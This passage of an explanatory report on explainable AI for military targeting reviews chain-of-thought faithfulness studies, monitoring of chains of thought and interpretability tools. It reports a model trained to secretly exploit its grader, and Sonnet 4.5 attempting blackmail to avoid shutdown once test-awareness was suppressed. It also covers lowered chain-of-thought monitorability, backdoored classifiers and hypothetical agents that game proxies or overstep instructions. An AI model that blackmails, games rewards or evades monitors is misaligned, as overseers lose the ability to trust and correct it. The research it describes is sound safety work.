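Counterfactuals are still useful because people who know nothing about neural networks can understand them, and testers can run them without access to the model's internals, for example by moving the hospital in Maoz's factory example. But these tests show only how the model behaves, and a launcher that drives out of the wood may get a lower score even though it is just as dangerous.

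### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin argued for readable models in a 2019 paper. She reasoned, roughly, that if a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Readable models include short lists of rules, small decision trees and scorecards that add up points. Rudin's best-known example uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use. An analyst could challenge such a model line by line, which is impossible with a saliency map.

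Rudin argues that people don't normally have to give up accuracy to get a model whose reasons they can read. DARPA had long assumed such a tradeoff, and its official Matt Turek still showed a chart of one in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021. But the chart is labeled "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and does not plot measurements. Rudin's case is strong where the data already come as meaningful columns, such as fuel deliveries or a ship's port calls. It is weaker for raw video and intercepted speech, where nobody has written a short list of rules that competes with a large network.

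A readable model can also take its inputs from a black box. A scorecard might add three points for "missile launcher present" and two for "arrived within 24 hours". Anyone can check the addition, but if a vision network supplied "missile launcher present", the reasons behind the most important line on the scorecard are still opaque.

Post-hoc methods remained in use after these criticisms, but they have done better as tools for engineers. Turek describes Guided Zoom, which compares the part of a picture that a classifier relied on with the evidence it relied on in training. If the two don't match, the software can correct the label. On a set of aircraft pictures, this raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%.

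Another DARPA-backed tool helped people find poisoned classifiers, whose training someone has tampered with so that a small mark in a picture triggers a wrong label. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. Such tampering is close to what the Pentagon says it fears from suppliers, although these were image classifiers, not language models.

Assessments of explanation techniques have not improved much. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's page for a project with US Air Force funding, calls current techniques generally "untrustworthy" and lists better ones among the project's goals.

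### Does a chain of thought report the real reasons?

An analyst can ask a language model for reasons or read its chain of thought. Many researchers treat that text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

Researchers usually test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check the chain of thought for any mention of the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

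In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint across 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. Individual models acknowledged the influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. An analyst gives a model a similar hint when the question reveals what the commander expects to hear.

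Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer. A crude keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. A commander who receives a one-page summary sees the equivalent of the answer, so keeping the chain of thought and letting reviewers read it would recover some information that the summary leaves out.

These percentages depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Newer models also use such clues less often. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used them so rarely that the company's existing tests had become less informative. The LessWrong post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this conclusion.

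*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a deeper objection to the method, arguing that failing to mention a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. No short narrative can include everything a network computes, and what an incomplete account does include may be true. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it helps the operator less. An analyst whose loaded question skewed a rating needs to know it did, whatever researchers call the omission.

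### When the written steps do matter

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made the best case for the chain of thought in August 2025. It suggested treating the text as a scratchpad that a model needs for complicated work, not as a confession. A model can use a clue like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, but it can't easily use one that takes several steps of arithmetic to decode, so those steps should show up in the text.

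To test this, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* used maths problems too hard for the models to solve and gave the models clues of varying difficulty. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. It also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether there had been one. This second model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not.

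Even that detector would take a lot of work to use if bad reasoning were rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 intelligence summaries depended on something improper. The detector would probably catch all ten but would also raise about 380 false alarms, so a reviewer would have to check about 39 alarms for every real case. METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably. In addition, maths problems with one correct answer are unlike most questions about an enemy's plans.

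Two experiments from 2026 support the idea that difficulty matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's final answer while the model was still writing. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. They compared it with a second language model that was given only the text. On questions that mainly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the answer was apparent from the text. The model went on writing what looked like deliberation after its answer was largely settled.

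As the text grew longer, accuracy from reading the text and accuracy from the probe improved at more similar rates on graduate-level science questions than on recall questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where zero means the rates were equal. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the difference fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so hard questions don't guarantee that the text reflects a model's actual reasoning.

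Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a small model's answers depended on its chain of thought. They took problems that the model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly, put an error into one written step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning. When they planted only numerical errors, the rate still rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on difficult arithmetic, which suggests that the task mattered more than the kind of error.

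Jia and Mu point out that a written step can steer an answer without fully describing what the network computed. The text reveals little about how the model got its answer on easy tasks, and a false statement in it is more likely to carry through to the conclusion on hard ones. This is a concern for anyone using agents, because an agent often picks up steps it did not produce, from a search result or another agent's notes. The models in this experiment were much smaller than those the Pentagon uses, and one trained specifically to reason passed on fewer of the errors.

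An analyst can also test a stated reason directly. *Position* (2026) describes tests that change the factor the chain of thought named as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model rates a convoy as hostile "because of its route", the analyst can submit the same report with an ordinary route. If the rating stays the same, the route was not decisive. A changed rating shows that the route mattered, but something the model never mentioned may have mattered too. The test takes a few minutes and requires no access to the model's internals. The paper proposes training models to pass such tests, which could make their explanations more faithful but would make the tests less useful as an independent check.

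### A frontier model that is harder to monitor

How much an agency can learn from chains of thought also depends on which model it buys. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor through its chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol in its alignment tests, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which people deliberately pushed the model to evade monitoring. The decrease is therefore not evidence that Astra is pursuing the wrong aims, but it makes that possibility harder for outsiders to rule out.

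Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which the network passes its work through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more before it writes each word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies may take the design further until the chain of thought reveals nothing (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A department that wants each new model within 30 days of release may need to retest a monitor that worked well on the last one. OpenAI concludes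 that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers look inside the network for the methods it uses to reach its outputs. Their simplest tool is the probe, which takes little computing power. But each probe tests for one thing that a researcher has chosen in advance, and it may find information that the network holds but never uses. Sparse dictionaries break the network's activity into thousands of recurring patterns that nobody has to specify in advance, though researchers must then work out what each pattern means. Attribution graphs trace which patterns led to a particular output. Other tools describe the activity in ordinary sentences, which are easy to read but may be made up.

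In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a method that sits near the cheap end of this range. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model passes a long list of numbers, *h*, through a series of layers, and only the last layer's list is converted directly into words. The researchers measured how a small change to the list at an earlier layer ℓ tends to affect the final one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

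*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ℓ

Multiplying the numbers at layer ℓ by *J*ℓ translates them into the format of the last layer. The model's final step then turns them into a ranked list of words that the model is, on average, disposed to write at that point or later, whether or not it ever does.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the J-lens list at the middle layers. That alone doesn't show that the model used the idea, so the researchers swapped the part of the activity that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to "6".

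The researchers repeated the swap on 50 questions that required an unstated middle step. The model gave the answer that matched the swapped-in step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the pattern for "ant" already contained a "6". Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the number, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

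An intervention like this is much stronger evidence than a reading, and it sometimes contradicts one. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish. Likewise, an officer who saw "hostile" in a list of this kind could not conclude that the word had produced the rating.

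Researchers can predict a behaviour from a network's internals without having found what controls it. Jia and Mu's probes predicted quite well whether Gemma would follow a planted error, but pushing the network's activity along the direction a probe had found did not change the outcome in any of 11,556 attempts. A more elaborate version with eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the model would have followed the error.

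The most interesting results for Maoz's argument concern hidden aims. Another team had trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that graded it and to conceal this. On ordinary requests, such as one for a banana bread recipe, Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the model's J-lens lists. Neither word appeared in the lists for a comparison model without the hidden aim. This is progress towards checking what a system is pursuing. But the researchers knew the aim and could count the right words, whereas an auditor examining a planning system would not know whether to look for "hospital", "ambulance" or something else.

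The method can also help show whether a test result can be trusted. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but did so in none of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers suppressed those words inside the network, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still did not attempt blackmail in the great majority of runs, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But a tester who had counted only the first 180 runs would have underestimated the model's tendency to blackmail.

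Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It can identify only ideas that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", the term for instructions hidden in outside material, appears as two separate words. It shows which ideas are active but not how they relate, a serious gap when the question is who is about to attack whom. Its word lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers and sometimes make none in later layers. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the part of the network that the lens reads. For these reasons, the researchers do not claim that monitoring a model with the lens would be enough to catch every harmful plan.

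### What an officer could use in minutes

The main obstacle is now reading the lists. Computing them takes only one extra multiplication per layer. A one-page target summary of 500 words might contain about 650 fragments of text. At the 25 layers the researchers typically report, that makes more than 16,000 ranked lists of words. An officer with ten minutes can't read them all, and a specialist who could would still need to run interventions to find out which words mattered.

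Software could do the first sorting, and one case in the paper suggests what it might look for. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens output was full of words such as "fake" and "fraud", but the model's reply ignored the results without mentioning that they looked false. An analyst would want an alert that the model had dismissed a document and not said so. Before anyone relied on such an alert, testers would have to establish how often it was wrong on real intelligence reports, and repeat this for each new model. They would also need access to the network's internal activity, which companies do not normally give customers who use a model through an online service.

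The defence projects described here have not reached that point. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists three case studies for its Air Force-funded work: synthetic weather radar maps for planning flights, medical images with the signs of disease highlighted, and screens for assessing cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA's published examples mostly explain image classifiers. Neither describes a way to read a language model's internal activity that an officer could use before approving a strike, though classified work may have gone further. For now, the check an officer could most realistically make in the time available is to change the stated reason, resubmit the question and see whether the answer changes.

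## Do explanations improve the judgement of analysts and officers?

An officer who tests an explanation by changing a stated reason and resubmitting the question may learn something true about the model and still make the wrong decision. Even a faithful explanation can take too long to read, and people can be convinced by one that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without them.

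### Why more trust may not mean better decisions

Explanations improve judgement when they help people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. People show automation bias when they accept an output that their own evidence should have led them to reject, and algorithm aversion when they reject one they should have accepted.

It isn't always obvious whether a mistake came from too much trust in a system or too little. Wood blames the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner partly on the crew's overconfidence in their ship's combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same disaster as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

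Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table gives invented results for three versions of the officer's screen.

| What the officer sees | Right targets accepted (of 80) | Wrong targets accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
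| With an informative explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of accepted targets from 74 to 90, and officers who used it would probably say they trusted the system more. But they would not make more correct decisions, because eight of the 16 additional targets would be right and eight wrong. If striking the wrong building does more harm than missing a launcher, the explanation makes the results worse. With the informative explanation, officers accept only two more targets but make 14 more correct decisions.

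A simple measure captures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones:

discrimination = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

The gap between how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones is 30 percentage points for the recommendation alone (80% − 50%), zero with the persuasive explanation (90% − 90%) and 70 points with the informative one (90% − 20%). Researchers can calculate this gap only if they know which outputs are right. This is easy to establish for pictures of launchers, but much harder for judgements about whether a strike is worth the risk to civilians.

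### What DARPA learned from 12,700 participants

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tested explanations on two kinds of problem. In the first, an algorithm picked items out of a large collection of pictures and video, and an analyst had to decide which were good enough to report as evidence. In the second, an operator had to decide when to rely on an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone.

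About 12,700 people took part in the experiments. In DARPA's own 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that researchers guided only about 1,900 of them. The other 10,800 did the tasks unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people complete small online jobs for pay. Most of the results are therefore better evidence about people in general than about analysts who have to defend their findings to sceptical senior officers.

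Study participants preferred systems that explained their decisions but did not always perform better with them. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, so an officer who can plainly see a launcher gains nothing from a heat map of it. The effort of reading explanations could also cancel their benefit.

In a 2024 Australian experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked them to shoot or hold fire (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some participants had help from vision AI, which detects and labels the objects on a screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people were confident about what they saw, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers conclude that some of the worry about such systems is premature and that some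 of the optimism may be unfounded.

DARPA's most encouraging result was that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, which is when an officer most needs a reason to reject its output. For example, an officer who learns that the detector responded to a concrete parking pad can reject the box it drew around an empty one. Gunning and colleagues also found that the measured benefit of an explanation could change over time, so one laboratory session may not predict how useful it will be after six months in a headquarters.

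DARPA had wanted psychologists on the programme to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the experiments. This proved too ambitious, and they produced descriptive models instead. Gunning and colleagues also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. Designers therefore still have to test each new explanation with the people who will use it.

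Changing the procedure people follow has helped more than most changes to what they see on the screen. A DARPA team at Oregon State University adapted the army's after-action review, in which soldiers compare what they intended with what happened and work out why they differed. In the team's version, people watch an AI play a strategy game and stop at intervals to record what they expected, what it did and what might explain the difference. Roli Khanna and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on people who knew this kind of game. Those who used it were almost six times as likely to find any given fault in the AI as those who did not, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real.

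Finding a system's real faults is much closer to good judgement than reporting trust in it. But a review takes time and examines past decisions, so it suits training and testing better than approving a strike. A unit could review last month's nominations, discover that the launcher detector is unreliable in snow, and tell the officer on shift. This would also be a practical way for handlers to gain the familiarity Wood wants them to have.

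### When explanations persuade people of wrong answers

Studies outside the armed forces have often found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

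A person who can't easily check an AI's explanation may take the fact that it gave one as a sign of competence. But when Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help in a 2023 study, they found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard maze much quicker to check. For an AI that identifies a launcher in an image, the equivalent might be a close-up of the vehicle beside a reference picture. It is difficult to think of an equivalent for a forecast of what an enemy commander will do next week, because the analyst has nothing to check the explanation against.

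Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to do this, such as asking participants to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. These reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A department that judges software by how much its staff use it, as Hegseth's memo directs, would probably drop those designs.

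Kahn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti. They write that designs work best against automation bias when they encourage people to verify outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that these results are not isolated. In 2022 Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no advice. But they detected no effect from adding explanations to the same advice, so the benefit seems to have come from the advice itself.

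In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and explanations made no significant difference. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites this work to warn against assuming that teams of people and machines will perform well.

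The combined teams still did better than people working alone, which is the comparison that matters when a person has to make the final decision, so the finding is less bad for military use than it sounds. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and hardly any of the experiments concerned military work. Even so, the results mean that anyone who claims a particular explanation will improve officers' decisions has the burden of proving it.

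### A replica targeting system and 2,015 Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is one of the few studies to test explanations on military staff. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. They looked for automation bias but found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened to cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explainable AI features reduced the aversion. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), adding them also "promotes more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations".

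*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they asked whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer people because they worried about AI's limits and about who would answer for errors. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, but more detailed information eliminated the difference.

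This is important evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will automatically obey a machine, because the participants served in an army that uses such systems and the screen resembled a real one. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve judgement, because willingness to approve a strike measures acceptance and doesn't show whether the participants approved the right strikes.

Suppose that 60% of participants approve a strike when a human analyst recommends it and 45% approve it when an AI does. If the researchers then add details, the difference could disappear because approval of the AI's recommendation rises to 60%, or because approval of the human's falls to 45% once participants see how weak the case is. Either change would remove the aversion to the AI's recommendation, but the researchers would need to know whether the strike was justified to tell whether participants'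 judgement had improved.

"Aversion" in the table meant rejecting a correct output, but in the Israeli experiments it meant giving less weight to a machine than to a person with the same information. That can be reasonable, because an officer can call a human analyst to ask how sure she is about the second floor, and may know that she has been right about this district before. A commander might also want extra caution when many civilians are at risk, even if the researchers count it as a bias.

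A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, wrote that the version with explanations showed three points of source data for each strike. If so, participants received evidence about the target, of the kind an intercept or a sighting might provide, rather than an account of how the network reached its recommendation. Most officers probably want such evidence, which lets them check whether the case for the strike is good. But a list of sources can be accurate even if the model relied on something else.

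Researchers could use the same replica to test judgement by planting errors in some of the cases. For example, one file might contain a photograph taken before a clinic moved into the building, and another might count the same intercept twice. If explanations help, participants who see them should reject more of the faulty cases without rejecting more of the sound ones. "More thoughtful evaluations" make that result more likely but don't guarantee it, because an officer can consider a case carefully and still approve the wrong building.

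Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, and calls for more research on the conditions that push people towards one bias or the other. A good starting point for that research is the finding that details changed people's responses, because an army can change what its screens show much faster than it can change its officers' attitudes.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

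In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on a task with known answers but no explanations. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more. In most rounds they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

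The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 cases (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both totals include cases in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

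The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the groups, but say that they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that more of the public were guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right, about what chance would give, while cadets got 77%. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. Knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

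The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' cases and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of rounds, would produce about 519 cases in all, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include cases in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

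In most of the 229 reported rejections, the cadet had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change. If the AI was right in about half of those 516 cases, counting all 229 as rejections would mean that cadets ignored correct advice nearly nine times in ten. If they did as well in these rounds as in practice, only about 60 of their first answers in the 258 cases where the AI was right would have been wrong, and the number of genuine rejections would be a few dozen. The cadets may still have been too reluctant to take good advice, but these figures do not establish it.

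Cadets responded to what they were told about an adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not, whereas the public barely reacted to the difference. This suggests that future officers pay attention to test results, which people who put testing first will welcome. In the experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other one, so cadets who gave it more weight were behaving sensibly but gained nothing by it. The result therefore doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

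The test could not measure what happens when a system misses something, because participants only classified aircraft that were already on the screen and never had to notice one that the AI had failed to detect. An explanation attached to each yellow box would not reveal a launcher that the detector had missed.

### What officers say they trust

Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but followed wrong AI advice about half as often. The score also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice. Asking people how much they trust AI is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they respond to wrong advice.

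This limits what Lushenko's survey can show, although its respondents were much more experienced. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for high command, about AI that would help leaders decide on the use of force. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions with randomly varied features so that a researcher can work out how much each feature affects their judgement. One description might offer a precise system under human control with international oversight, and the next might change only the oversight.

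The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. Officers who thought Congress should approve military AI also trusted it more. The officers weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which Lushenko takes as evidence against claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

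Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But his respondents judged descriptions of systems and never had to spot an error in one. A department can use the survey to learn which safeguards would make senior officers willing to adopt AI. An officer facing a doubtful target needs a different kind of help, because oversight and a good record for precision don't show whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

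### What an analyst needs from an explanation

Besides deciding whether to accept an output, intelligence analysts must fit it together with other evidence and defend the result. In a 2021 framework for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, Chris Baber, Emily McCormick and Ian Apperly argue that an explanation works when the person giving it and the person receiving it agree on which features of a situation matter and why. An explanation should therefore suit its audience, and the audience should be able to ask questions.

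Suppose a model flags a convoy because of its route, while the analyst cares more about who owns the trucks. A fixed list of the model's reasons would not address the analyst's concern. If the analyst can ask whether the rating would change under a different owner, the difference becomes clear, and it may show that the model or the analyst has missed something. The framework gives a reasoned account of what analysts need, but it does not show how much meeting those needs would improve their judgement.

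A controlled experiment written up for the US intelligence community in 2023 found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when they worked with AI agents whose recommendations were easier to explain. Yet people who rated themselves as experts were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time, and a follow-up survey suggested that this was a conscious choice. Most military studies lack this kind of evidence of improved accuracy. But the agents recommended settings for a user interface, which is a very different task from telling an analyst what a ship is carrying.

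Horowitz and Kahn found a parallel to this difference between experts and non-experts in an earlier study of 9,000 adults, from which the cadet study drew its public sample. People who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were better balanced. An agency that gives all its analysts a one-hour introduction to AI might therefore move some of them from too little trust to too much. That is a reason to measure analysts' decisions before and after training, rather than only recording attendance.

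Most of these experiments used systems that gave a label or a recommendation. A language model also produces a fluent argument for its answer, which may be much more persuasive than a heat map. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

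Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Expanding a target summary from one page to three may therefore make a senior officer more confident without providing any better reason to approve the target.

These experiments did not test trained analysts, who learn to question where a report came from and might do better. But the analyst in the Chinese ship episode accepted a chatbot's finding, so training may not always be enough. Kim's results suggest that a link to the original manifest is likely to be a better safeguard than another paragraph of reasons from the language model, provided the analyst opens it.

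### When nobody knows that an algorithm was involved

Participants in the Israeli and West Point experiments were told whether advice came from a person or a machine. Officers in a headquarters may not be told. The NZ Herald reports that intelligence reports delivered to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. An officer who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved can't be averse to it and has no reason to ask for its explanation.

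This may partly explain why the experiments seem to contradict the accounts from Gaza, in which one officer described spending 20 seconds on each target. Participants in an experiment also know that somebody is watching, and they have no queue of other targets and no superior pressing them to finish quickly. However, Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, consider the early reports of decisions made in seconds probably incorrect. They attribute what happened to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

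If they are right, studies of individual bias address only part of the problem. When an army orders its officers to accept a system's outputs above a certain score, even an officer who would have been sceptical in a laboratory will follow the order. Kahn and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest testing it with teams instead of individuals. They also want studies of sergeants and mid-career officers, since cadets have not yet worked under a commander who needs a quick decision.

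Armed forces could get better evidence from their own exercises. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly plant known errors, such as an outdated photograph or a mislabelled truck, and show explanations to only half of its reviewers. If explanations raised the share of errors that reviewers caught from 50% to 70%, about 93 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. The exercise should include as many sound targets as planted errors, so that reviewers who reject everything don't appear to have good judgement.

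## Do operators and machines share goals and limits?

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice when a system gets a fact wrong, but they would not expose a system that gets its facts right while pursuing something its operator never asked for. Ordinary tests can also miss such a system, because test writers often measure success the same way its builders do.

### How goals come apart

Engineers can train a system only on something they can measure, and the measure rarely captures everything people want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a targeting tool that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. If training rewarded the tool for confirmed targets, the number of confirmed targets was its proxy objective, and that number could keep rising while the tool neglected the targets that mattered. They also warn that a system may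 give operators the answer they hope for, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. Training can cause this if it rewards answers that people like.

Sometimes the measure is fine but the operator leaves out a limit, as with the hospital in Maoz's example. An analyst might ask an agent to find out who owns a ship, and the agent might send an enquiry to the shipping company, alerting it that someone is interested. The analyst didn't write "don't alert the owner" because any colleague would have known not to.

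A system can also learn behaviour that matches the goal in training but not afterwards, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that is rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine and may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. This can happen even with a sensible objective, because following doctrine and making good decisions went together in the training examples.

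A system may apply an instruction too broadly. An officer who tells an agent to clear old alerts from the queue may mean only those someone has reviewed, but the agent may close every alert more than a day old, including three that nobody has opened.

These faults need different repairs. A better measure fixes a proxy objective, but someone still has to write down an unstated limit or enforce it in software. Tests on unfamiliar cases can expose a bad habit. The agent can guard against reading an instruction too broadly by listing the alerts it is about to close and waiting for approval, although an officer may approve a long list without reading it.

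### A model that agrees perfectly with the analysts

A proxy objective can be very hard to spot when it comes from the organisation's own records. Suppose an intelligence agency receives 10,000 reports in a month, of which 50 describe real threats. Its analysts escalated 200 reports to senior staff, and 20 of those were real. The agency wants to find threats, but its files mostly record what analysts did, so engineers train a model to predict which reports an analyst would escalate. The model learns to do this perfectly:

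| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

On its own measure the model scores 100%. Judged by what the agency wanted, it does much worse:

Share of flags that are right: 20 / 200 = 10%

Share of threats found: 20 / 50 = 40%

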